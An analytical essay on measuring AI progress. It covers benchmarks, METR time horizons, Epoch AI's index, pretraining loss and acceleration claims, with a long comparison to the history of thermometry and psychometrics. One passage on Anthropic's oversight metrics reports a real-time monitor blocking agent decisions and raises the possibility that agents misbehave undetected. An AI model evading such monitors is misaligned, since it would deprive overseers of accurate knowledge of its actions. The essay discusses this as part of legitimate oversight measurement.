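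The two tests gave such different results largely because GDPval supplies clear instructions for one piece of work, while freelance projects are longer and often involve video, 3D models or design. "Paid work", like "mathematics", is therefore not a single unit, and scores on both tests cannot exceed 100%. The choice of work still mattered a year later. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capability index, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

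Adoption figures depend on the wording of the question. The US Census Bureau began regularly asking businesses about AI in September 2023, when just under 4% said they used it to produce goods or services. In late 2025 it widened the question to cover any business function, and the share rose from about 10% to about 17%. Surveys of individuals also differ in whether they ask about occasional or regular use. Stewart reports that near-daily use has more than doubled, possibly because models improved, people learned what to do with them, or both. Any adoption share must level off as it nears 100%.

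Output per hour worked has a much longer record, with official US figures going back to 1947. It is also the measure closest to what economists mean by a transformative technology. But AI's effect on it is hard to see. If AI made people 25% more productive in 8% of all working hours, total output per hour would rise by 2%. Spread over four years, that would add half a percentage point a year to growth, while actual growth fell from roughly 5% in 2020 to about −1.5% in 2022.

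The delay can last decades. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but by 1920 electric motors supplied only about half of the power in American factories, and the large productivity gains came in the following decade. The economic historian Paul David explained that owners had to redesign their factories around the new motors to get the full benefit. AI may spread faster because customers need less new machinery to use it, but companies still have to reorganise their work.

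Economic statistics may well be the least bad summary of what AI did for a historian writing in 2080. But they are a poor basis for setting limits on new models, because a dangerous ability could exist for years before it affects productivity.

### Anthropic's proposed public metrics

AI research affects the pace of AI more than most other economic activities do. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute.

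Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It did not fully automate any of the work. To calculate the share, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy whose most detailed level has 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on Epoch AI's scale.

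This share is much closer than revenue to what people worried about runaway AI progress want to know, but it can't exceed 100% and may reach that limit soon. If it follows a logistic curve, the rise from 1% to 26% in six months would continue to about 92% six months later. Researchers also move on to other tasks once Claude takes one over, so a share based on their work at the time could stay flat while Claude's abilities grow. Anthropic could reduce this problem by continuing to rate the July 2026 tasks alongside newer ones, and by keeping the old rating model to check the new one against.

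The oversight figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August. A low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses bad behavior. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach human reviewers.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports Anthropic's estimates of how it used its research compute in a single week, 13–20 July. About 6% went to safety work and about 12% to research led by AI. Anthropic cautions that safety research often needs less compute than training frontier models, so the 6% understates the effort that goes into it. These shares could still show a change in priorities if Anthropic published them regularly using the same method.

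Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor these metrics, but their access may not be enough to let the public check the results. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, but other researchers cannot recalculate them from the original data the way they can recalculate the temperature record.

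## Can these series show whether AI progress is speeding up?

METR's staff went to Anthropic to find out whether AI progress was speeding up. Acceleration is harder to detect in a record than progress itself, because detecting it requires an even scale and data clean enough to compare slopes.

### Why faster warming took so long to detect

Temperature has a well-defined unit, but it still took decades of measurements to tell whether warming was speeding up. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf made a strong case that it was. They found that the world had warmed at about 0.35 °C per decade over the last ten years, compared with just under 0.2 °C per decade from 1970 to 2015.

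The main obstacle is natural variation from year to year. Suppose each year's temperature differs from the trend by a typical 0.1 °C, independently of the years around it. The standard error of a trend fitted to n years is then

error in °C per year = 0.1 / √(n(n² − 1) / 12)

The error of a ten-year trend is then 0.011 °C a year, or 0.11 °C per decade. For a thirty-year trend it is 0.02 °C per decade. The reported increase in the warming rate is about 0.15 °C per decade, which is 1.4 times the error of a ten-year trend. Chance alone would produce a change that large about one time in six.

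Foster and Rahmstorf therefore reduced the noise first. They estimated how much El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the Sun's output had warmed or cooled the planet at each point, and subtracted those effects from five datasets (NASA, NOAA, HadCRUT5, Berkeley Earth and ERA5). They then tested for acceleration by fitting a smooth curve and, separately, straight lines that change slope. They found acceleration with both methods in all five datasets, with more than 98% confidence. If the subtraction halves the noise to 0.05 °C, the same increase is 2.7 times the error.

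Other climate scientists, including Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues, have been more cautious. In 2024, they found no detectable change in the warming rate since the 1970s in most datasets, and calculated that the rate would have to rise by at least 55% for the change to be detectable. Both groups agree on the unit of measurement, and their results are compatible, since Foster and Rahmstorf report a rise of about 75% and had more recent data. The weak point in Foster and Rahmstorf's analysis is the subtraction of El Niño's effect. If some of the heat from the 2023–24 El Niño remains, the recent slope is too steep in all five datasets.

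### Three claims of faster AI progress

AI researchers report much larger changes in speed, from much shorter series.

| Series | Slower trend | Faster trend | Models | Where the trend changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 10 without reasoning training, 13 with it | Between the two kinds of model, from September 2024 |
| METR's time horizon | Doubles every 7 months (since 2019) | Doubles every 3.5 months (since 2024) | 6 behind the first claim of a speed-up | At the start of 2024 |
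| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falls 0.022 a year | Falls 0.156 a year | 13 in total | February 2026, from a two-segment fit |

Epoch AI produced the figures for the index by fitting one line to the non-reasoning models that set a record on release, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024 but had only six data points to support it. A later update with more models supported the speed-up.

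A line with a bend in it always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because it has more adjustable numbers. A commenter raises this objection in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, an online discussion of whether the bend in that trend is a fluke. The usual remedy is to test each line on data that wasn't used to fit it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for the first two series. It compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of a series, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one observation and repeated the test. On both series, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Several other upward-bending curves also did well, so the result favours acceleration over a steady trend but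 does not establish the rate.

Noise is a much smaller problem here than in the climate record. The 13 reasoning models scatter around their trend line by about 1.2 points, so the slope of 14 points a year has a standard error of about 0.6 points a year.

The slower rate is much less certain because it depends heavily on GPT-4. That model scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next record-holder, Claude 3 Opus, beat it by only 0.3 points almost a year later. A line fitted to the other nine non-reasoning models rises by about 11 points a year, which removes most of the difference between the two rates. Leaving GPT-4 out overstates the earlier rate, since the line then starts at the end of a lull. But GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130. Non-reasoning models were also already improving quickly in the spring of 2024, months before the first reasoning model.

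### Could harder tests explain both breaks in 2024?

A change in the tests could make two series speed up in the same year, so their agreement is not necessarily independent confirmation that AI progress sped up.

Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems. In Epoch AI's index, benchmarks released since 2024 have on average about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, meaning their scores rise more steeply with ability. The index estimates each benchmark's discrimination, which should prevent steeper tests from exaggerating progress, but only if all the benchmarks measure the same ability. If the newer ones mainly measure reasoning, the index increasingly measures reasoning too, and models trained to reason seem to pull ahead faster.

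METR's suite has a similar join between its shortest tasks, which are single steps, and its longer ones, most of which require many steps in a row. If one model gets each step right 90% of the time and another 95%, they are 5 percentage points apart on a single step. On a ten-step task, they succeed about 35% and 60% of the time, a gap of 25 points. As frontier models moved from single-step tasks to many-step ones, a steady improvement in reliability could have looked like a sudden speed-up.

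The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's scale, between about 2 and 30 minutes, would also make progress appear to speed up, because doublings in that range require less improvement in capability. The frontier crossed the range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025, just when the trend appeared to steepen.

Easier doublings at short horizons probably don't explain all of the speedup, because progress has stayed much faster than the old rate since models passed a 30-minute horizon. The horizon grew from 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about a working week in September 2026. That is roughly 3.5 doublings in 13 months, or one every 115 days, compared with one every 196 days in the old trend. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed in between and the longest horizons are very uncertain.

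Epoch AI ran its test on two more series, and the results point in different directions:

- WeirdML shows no acceleration. This favours the artefact, because a single benchmark has no changing mixture of old and new tests. Epoch AI offers another explanation, which is that models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. There is also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.
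- An index built from individual mathematics questions does accelerate. This favours a real change, because a shift from general knowledge to coding cannot affect an index with only one subject. However, among the main benchmarks in it, only MATH Level 5 dates from before 2024, and its discrimination is 30–40% lower than that of the later ones.

The time-horizon series is also some evidence that the acceleration is real, because METR bases the length of a task on how long people take, not on the models' scores. But all three accelerating series consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

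In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 break came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025.

Epoch AI's scores support this. OpenAI's standard models gained only about 3 points in the 17 months from GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Its reasoning models then gained 25 points in the 19 months from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's best model improved by about 11 points a year from July 2023 to June 2024, and by about 13 points a year from then to September 2025.

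If harder tests alone had caused the break, both companies' trends should have sped up at the same time, because their models took many of the same tests. More likely, OpenAI's models changed in some way that the new tests were especially good at detecting. The 2024 acceleration is therefore probably real for the kind of work the tests contain, but nobody can say how much of the doubling in speed came from the models and how much from the tests.

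### What happened to OpenAI's loss in 2026

OpenAI measured all its models on the same text, so a changing mixture of tests cannot explain the third break. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two line segments to the losses of 13 models released since 2022, leaving out an unreleased model that OpenAI also plotted. In this fit, the loss falls 7.1 times as fast after February 2026 as before.

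That ratio is sensitive to small changes in the earlier slope, which is close to zero. If loss had been falling by 0.039 a year before the break instead of 0.022, the same recent slope would give a ratio of 4 instead of 7. According to Techkoll, METR gives a range of 4 to 10, depending on how the trend is fitted.

Toby Ord attributes part of OpenAI's curve to a growing share of code in its training data, and suspects that the bend is an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and adds that OpenAI admits its test text is small. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing the same models' losses on ordinary prose, because Ord would be right if the bend disappeared there.

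Even if the measurement is sound, the bend may not mark a lasting change in speed. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research paying off at once. gw does not claim to know that this is the cause, but treats it as the default explanation that any alternative must improve on, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

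The two readings lead to different forecasts. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 over more than four years, an average of about 0.05 a year. If the company has merely caught up, the decline should slow to about that average, and the loss should take more than a year to reach 0.70, the level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities. If the recent rate continues, the loss would reach 0.70 in under five months.

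Anthropic's data only partly support a general acceleration. METR thinks the loss curve Kaplan published on 4 December also steepens in 2026, but less clearly, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That difference fits gw's account.

In a research note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, three of its researchers suggest why neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own has a matching break in 2026. A model's performance depends on its pretraining and on how well it uses additional text to reason, and the balance between the two has shifted over time. Reasoning may have driven OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025, and pretraining may have driven it in 2026. Overall capability could then rise steadily while progress in each sped up and slowed down. If so, a bend in the loss curve is poor evidence that AI progress as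 a whole is speeding up.

### A forecast that progress would level off

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that a levelling-off fits METR's data just as well as exponential growth does. It fits an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of the 15 frontier models in METR's original data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve is steepest at 6 June 2025, so by this estimate growth slowed after that date.

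An S-curve of this kind reaches half its maximum at its steepest point. Frontier models had horizons of about two hours in mid-2025, so a curve that was steepest then has a ceiling of roughly four hours, or about six on METR's later task suite, where GPT-5's horizon is longer. The preprint is dated 5 February 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which has an estimated horizon of 12 hours. That estimate alone could not rule out the curve, because its confidence interval starts at 5.3 hours, below the six-hour ceiling. Later in the year, models reached horizons of a working week, far above the ceiling.

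Ge and colleagues fitted their curve in a way that let a handful of models from 2025 largely determine where it would flatten. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. In their fit, missing GPT-5's 138 minutes by 10% adds more to the total error than overestimating GPT-2's 2 seconds a hundredfold.

Ge and colleagues also offered a more complex version, in which a model's horizon depends on basic ability multiplied by a contribution from reasoning, each with its own S-curve. In this version, basic ability passed its steepest point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then drops below it. METR's original trend, continued from GPT-5 at one doubling every 196 days, gives about 15 hours for September 2026. The reported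 horizon was about 40 hours, well above even METR's trend, which Ge and colleagues thought might be too high.

Ge and colleagues' more general argument still holds. They prove that the product of several S-curves, spaced out in time, can keep growing until the last one flattens. A long exponential trend could therefore be followed soon by a plateau, unless another advance on the scale of reasoning arrives. They say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

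### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic used evidence that no public series contains. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

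METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

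The chart is also consistent with more than one trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it and found that a one-off jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration is harder to rule out. The distinction matters for forecasts because only the steeper slope would keep adding extra gains every year.

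METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year. On this basis, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, possibly less than a year away.

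That extrapolation depends on what caused the speedup, which nostalgebraist disputes. OpenAI's trend doubled in speed when the company began large-scale training of models to reason, and no one credited AI assistance for that. Anthropic's trend doubled in speed about a year later. Anthropic may have made the same advance later, in which case its speedup is a single gain and need not lead to further ones.

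Epoch AI's public scores don't show a second break in the trend for the frontier as a whole. The best score rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Those scores leave out unreleased models and everything since the summer, so we can't use them to rule out a more recent speed-up. Naam adds that OpenAI's task horizon on its own employees' work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

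METR saw more than these public figures, but says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Future data from OpenAI could help distinguish between the two explanations. OpenAI's engineers also work with capable AI agents, and the company has already had its gain from reasoning, so if AI assistance is the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, the rise in OpenAI's index scores should speed up a second time.

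## Could AI capability become a measurable quantity, as temperature did?

Researchers need a scale with even steps to say that AI progress has doubled in speed, and nobody has shown that any AI measure has even steps. Temperature once had the same problem. People could tell that one thing was hotter than another long before they could say how much hotter, and working out how to do that took from about 1600 to the 1880s. The philosopher Hasok Chang told this history in a 2004 book, and NYU's lecture slides on the book, *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce much of its data.

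### Fixed points that moved

The earliest temperature instruments were thermoscopes, which showed only whether something had become hotter or colder. To add a numbered scale, makers needed fixed points, things that are always at the same temperature. Around 1600, Sanctorius used snow and a candle flame. Joachim Dalencé suggested freezing water and melting butter in 1688, and Isaac Newton used melting snow and blood heat in 1701. In 1693, Edmond Halley complained that every workman kept his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another".

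By 1741, Anders Celsius was using melting ice and boiling water as fixed points, but water doesn't always boil at the same temperature. It boils at a lower temperature when air pressure is low, so in 1776 a Royal Society committee recommended a standard pressure. In 1812, Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water also boiled at different temperatures in different containers, at 101.2 °C in glass and 100.0 °C in metal. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask to remove the dissolved air from his water, which then reached 112 °C before it boiled. Henry Cavendish's remedy was to hold the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. A century later, John Aitken found that this works only because ordinary air contains dust.

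AI researchers have similar reference points. Epoch AI anchors its capability index to two models, but their makers can withdraw them. Groups of people could also serve, though, like Newton's blood heat, they are familiar to everyone but variable. An open-weight model with a fixed set of questions would be steadier. The instructions for testing it would have to be as detailed as the Royal Society's, because a model's score can depend heavily on how much reasoning it is allowed to do.

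### Checking a thermometer without a better one

Fixed points determine only two readings on a thermometer. To mark the degrees in between, the thermometer maker has to know how far the mercury rises for each degree. Learning this requires comparing the mercury with the true temperature, which requires a thermometer that already works. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

Makers usually assumed that their liquid expanded evenly. The NYU slides give the readings of three thermometers that agree at 0 °C and 100 °C:

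| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three put these temperatures in the same order but space them differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicist Ernst Mach concluded in 1896 that there was no fact about which liquid expanded most evenly until people chose one as the standard.

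De Luc had tried to find the best thermometer fluid in 1772 by mixing equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points, which should give a temperature halfway between them, or 40 on his 80-degree scale. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he declared mercury the best. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton objected in 1808 that mixing experiments were of little use until someone had established this, and establishing it required a trustworthy thermometer.

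In work published in 1847, Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, which he could do without knowing the true temperature. Mercury thermometers disagreed when they were made from different kinds of glass. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, one mercury thermometer read 354 °C and another read 360.5 °C. Air thermometers differed by no more than 0.3 °C up to about 340 °C, even when Regnault filled them with air of different densities. This made air the better instrument, but as NYU points out, Regnault did not show that air expands evenly, so his air thermometers could all have been wrong in the same way.

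A version of Regnault's test is possible for AI because Epoch AI and Anthropic have each built a capability index. The indexes use different units, but if each index's units stay the same size along its scale, the relative sizes of the gaps between models should be the same on both. The table shows how far each model is along the way from GPT-4o to o3, using values from Epoch AI's original scale and the figures Kaplan published for Anthropic's index.

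| Model | Epoch AI | Share of the way | Anthropic | Share of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 0% | 127 | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 43% | 137 | 45% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 69% | 142.5 | 70% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 100% | 149 | 100% |

The agreement is very close. However, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and used much of its data, so comparing the two indices is like comparing two mercury thermometers made from nearly the same glass. Both indices also assume a logistic curve, and any distortion from that assumption would affect them equally.

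Measures of different types agree much less, and they differ far more than mercury and alcohol thermometers ever did. Epoch AI's index has risen in roughly straight lines, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. Lewis points out that if hours of work measured capability directly, the update from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, with one of 719, would have added more capability than the whole previous history of AI. Counted in doublings, the same update is a step of 1.3, compared with 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. The logarithmic scale is more believable and matches Epoch AI's index well. That is a reason to prefer it, but it doesn't prove that equal steps on the scale are equal gains in capability.

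### A degree that depends on no substance

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition of temperature that did not depend on mercury, air or any other material, and he found one in the theory of heat engines. In 1824, Sadi Carnot had argued that the efficiency of an ideal engine depends only on the temperatures at which it takes in and gives out heat. In 1848, Thomson proposed defining the degree so that a unit of heat falling by one degree through such an engine would do the same amount of work anywhere on the scale.

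James Joule then convinced him that engines turn some of their heat into work, which Carnot's theory had not allowed for. In 1854, Thomson adopted a new definition:

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Here Q₁ is the heat that an ideal engine takes in at temperature T₁, and Q₂ is the heat it gives out at T₂. For an engine running between boiling water and melting ice, Q₁/Q₂ is about 1.366. If melting ice is at T and boiling water is 100 degrees higher, then (T + 100)/T = 1.366, and T is about 273. The definition therefore gives the scale a true zero as well as even steps.

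Theory allowed more than one scale, however. According to NYU's figures, 200 °C on an air thermometer is about 180 on the 1848 scale but almost exactly 200 on the 1854 scale, with zero at the melting point of ice on both. Thomson settled on the 1854 definition, which nearly matched the instruments people already trusted.

Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Thomson and Joule forced gases through a narrow opening and measured how much they cooled. An ideal gas would not cool at all, and Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that an ideal gas's behaviour is linearly related to absolute temperature. From the cooling, Thomson and Joule worked out how far a real air thermometer strays from the absolute scale. At 300 °C the error was only 0.4 degrees. They had used ordinary thermometers to find this correction, but a method from 1887, due to Hugh Callendar and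 Henri Le Chatelier, resolves the apparent circularity by correcting the thermometer, using it to calculate a better correction, and repeating until the changes become negligible.

AI has no counterpart to Carnot's theory. The closest it has is the regular fall in pretraining loss as computing power grows. Lewis calls this relationship fairly lawlike and wonders whether effective compute hints at an AI version of Carnot's engine. But models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do, so loss cannot define capability. Temperature appears in the laws of gases, engines and radiation. AI researchers would need a law that includes capability itself and holds whichever tests they use to measure it. So far, capability scores mainly predict other test scores.

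### Is there one capability to measure?

Thermometer readings could converge because a body in equilibrium has only one temperature. If a model's ability to write code and its ability to read maps are separate properties, better tests will not converge on a single number.

The main evidence for one underlying capability is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Psychologists use factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden abilities that would explain such correlations. David Ilić applied the method to language models in 2023 and found a single general factor.

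Other studies have found more than one factor. Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and Greg Burnham found two in a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI. The ADeLe Team, which developed the 18 difficulty scales mentioned earlier, contrasts these results with Ilić's and attributes the disagreement to differences in the models and tests. Burnham, for example, used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

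A short calculation shows how much the choice of models matters. If every pair among k tests has a correlation of r, the largest component accounts for this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of 3 units across models, and models' particular talent for each test has a standard deviation of 1 unit. The correlation between two tests is then 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, and with ten tests the first principal component explains 91% of the variance. Among only the leading models of one season, general ability might have a standard deviation of 0.5 units. The correlation then falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2, and the share of variance explained falls to 28%, although the tests and the spread of particular talents are unchanged.

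A large general factor in data that runs from weak models to strong ones therefore shows mainly that newer and bigger models are better at nearly everything. That is enough to justify a long-run index, but it is little help in judging whether one number can separate this month's leading models. The ADeLe Team considers it inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three capabilities and that their abilities are uneven. The calculation suggests that both can be true, since a general factor can dominate over ten years and still explain little of the variation among close rivals.

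Their other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that factor analysis detects only abilities that vary among those tested. If every model of a generation can write grammatical English, or none can control a robot, that ability does not show up in the correlations. Factor analysis is safer for people because human abilities have kept much the same structure for generations. Lewis adds that the general factor in people is not the same as the one in models, and expects both to look weaker if models took intelligence tests and people took AI benchmarks.

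Epoch AI accepts that a single number cannot cleanly capture capability and says it chose one for simplicity. A single number leaves out, for example, the different strengths of Claude and Gemini models.

### Michell's objection and the Rasch model

The psychologist Joel Michell raises a more basic doubt about all such scales. In *History and Philosophy of Measurement*, Michell (2004) defines measuring something as estimating its ratio to a unit, which is possible only if the thing is a quantity. He accuses psychometricians, who design and analyse mental tests, of assuming that intelligence and similar traits are quantities without seriously checking.

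Michell also argues that they are not, and Larroulet Philippi examines his argument in detail in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* The difference between 1 cm and 2 cm is of the same kind as the difference between 2 cm and 4 cm, so the two can be compared. In mathematics, the skills that separate an easy question from a moderate one are of a different kind from those that separate a moderate question from a very hard one. Learning long division and learning to prove theorems would both improve a model, but Michell would say that neither improvement is twice as large as the other, because they are not amounts of the same thing.

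Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied in 2004 that psychometricians do test the assumption, if indirectly. They propose a statistical model in which ability is a quantity and check whether people's answers fit it. The strictest common version is the Rasch model, a logistic curve with the same steepness for every question:

odds of a correct answer = e^(ability − difficulty)

If one AI model is 0.69 units more able than another, its odds of answering correctly are twice as high on every question, since e^0.69 is about 2. On a question that the weaker model gets right 33% of the time, the stronger one succeeds 50% of the time, and where the weaker one reaches 67%, the stronger one reaches 80%. The comparison does not depend on which questions the testers chose, but it fails if the stronger model's lead doubles the odds on some questions and multiplies them by ten on others, as may happen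 with real answers.

AI benchmarks lack the equal steepness that the Rasch model requires. With Epoch AI's steepness values, a 10-point lead on its index multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI therefore has to estimate a separate steepness for each benchmark, and loses the property that makes the Rasch model attractive. Lewis thinks researchers might, with difficulty, assemble a set of benchmarks with nearly equal steepness.

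Even a perfect fit to the Rasch model would not settle whether capability is a quantity. Michell's favourite example is a scale of elderly people's independence, based on whether they can do things such as climb stairs, bathe and dress. Data from the scale are said to fit the model, yet it is hard to see what single quantity a person has less of after losing the ability to climb stairs, and less still after losing the ability to bathe. Lewis makes a similar point about AI. A Rasch scale measures the odds of answering questions correctly, and equal steps in those odds need not be equal steps in mathematical ability. The best chess engines never lose to people, so their odds of winning are practically unlimited, but few would call them infinitely better at chess.

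Larroulet Philippi does not think Michell's argument is decisive. Michell treats an ability as a list of things someone can do. Many psychometricians treat it as a hidden property that causes those performances, much as temperature causes mercury to rise, and one cause can have many kinds of effects. Michell's definition would also undermine the ordering of people by ability, which he wants to keep. If each of two people can do something the other cannot, neither list contains the other, so neither person ranks higher, and AI models often differ in this way.

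But supposing that a hidden quantity exists is only a start. Larroulet Philippi says that its defenders have to build theories that use the quantity to make predictions, and then test those predictions. AI researchers have barely begun to do this, and many critics say that psychologists mostly have not done it either.

### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Borsboom calls a test valid if the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause differences in the results. A reasoning benchmark fails this standard if models lose marks mainly because they lack some piece of knowledge.

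The ADeLe Team used their 18 scales to rate which abilities the questions in 14 benchmarks require, and compared the results with what the designers said each benchmark measured. Their validity score is the number of abilities that the designers claimed and the benchmark measured, divided by the number that were claimed, measured or both. The highest score was 40%, for SciBench, a set of university science problems, where two of the five abilities matched. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, scored 17%. Nine of the 14 scored zero, including question sets from the SAT and the LSAT, the American law school entrance test.

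A test that scores zero can still be useful. The SAT, for example, was designed to help colleges choose students, which a test can do without isolating one ability. An AI model produced the ratings using the team's own definitions, and a different list of abilities would give different scores. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a benchmark's name as a description of what it measures.

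The team's alternative predicts better. For 15 models, they used the 18 scales to predict which questions each model would answer correctly. They scored the predictions from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation of successes from failures). The average was 0.82 on new questions from tasks used to fit the method and 0.80 on tasks that were not. Such a small drop suggests that the scales capture something general about difficulty. The results don't show that the scales have even steps, because unevenly spaced scales can also predict success and failure well. They also cover no models newer than early 2025.

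### How good a scale to expect

The ADeLe Team thinks capability is too mixed for one scale. Lewis leans the same way and compares it with skill at football. Sprinting speed has a unit, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better, and nobody has a formula that combines speed, vision and ball control into one true total. Measuring players by earnings or championships instead gives gaps of a completely different size. Straight-line and exponential charts of AI capability differ for the same reason, and more data of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement.

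Others are encouraged by the success of thermometry, although most of them are writing about people, not AI. Larroulet Philippi names psychometricians such as Stenner, Bond and Fox, who accept that current scales fall short but still expect some human traits to become measurable. Chang and Ann-Sophie Barwich have defended the prospects for measuring sensations. Michell answers that temperature's success proves little about other cases: "it does not follow that all concepts admitting degrees are quantitative".

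Lewis sees some hope for AI here. Models do not get tired, and researchers can reset them and repeat a test thousands of times. Researchers can also disable parts of a model to see what changes, which they could never do to a person. But he also notes that thermometers roughly agreed from early on, that everyone shared a sense of hot and cold, and that ice and steam provided natural reference points. People disagree about how capable AI is even when they use the same models, and benchmark designers keep changing the tests to suit the newest models. The analogy seems more promising for narrow abilities, such as repairing software, than for capability in general. Software repair has clear successes and failures and a wide range of difficulty, and a theory of how errors build up over many steps might one day provide a unit of measurement.

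A third option is to do without equal steps on a scale. Lewis advises replacing questions about general capability with specific ones and answering each with its own evidence. For the risk of cyberattacks, that evidence could include security incidents and insurance premiums. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, took a related approach in June 2025, when it published scales on which experts assign AI systems to described levels of capability. These levels must be in the right order, but the gaps between them need not be equal.

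Rankings also carry a lot of information. Lewis found a correlation of about 0.97 between models' scores on Epoch AI's index and their simple ranking, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of scores. People can often rank the gaps between models too. Most would agree that GPT-2 and GPT-4 are further apart than GPT-4 and GPT-4o, even if they couldn't say by how much. These rankings are enough to choose a model, or to require new safeguards once a system can carry out a particular kind of attack. But we would need more than rankings to tell whether the pace of progress rose by 30% or doubled, or to set a limit several steps above any existing system, because nobody has yet seen what those levels look like.
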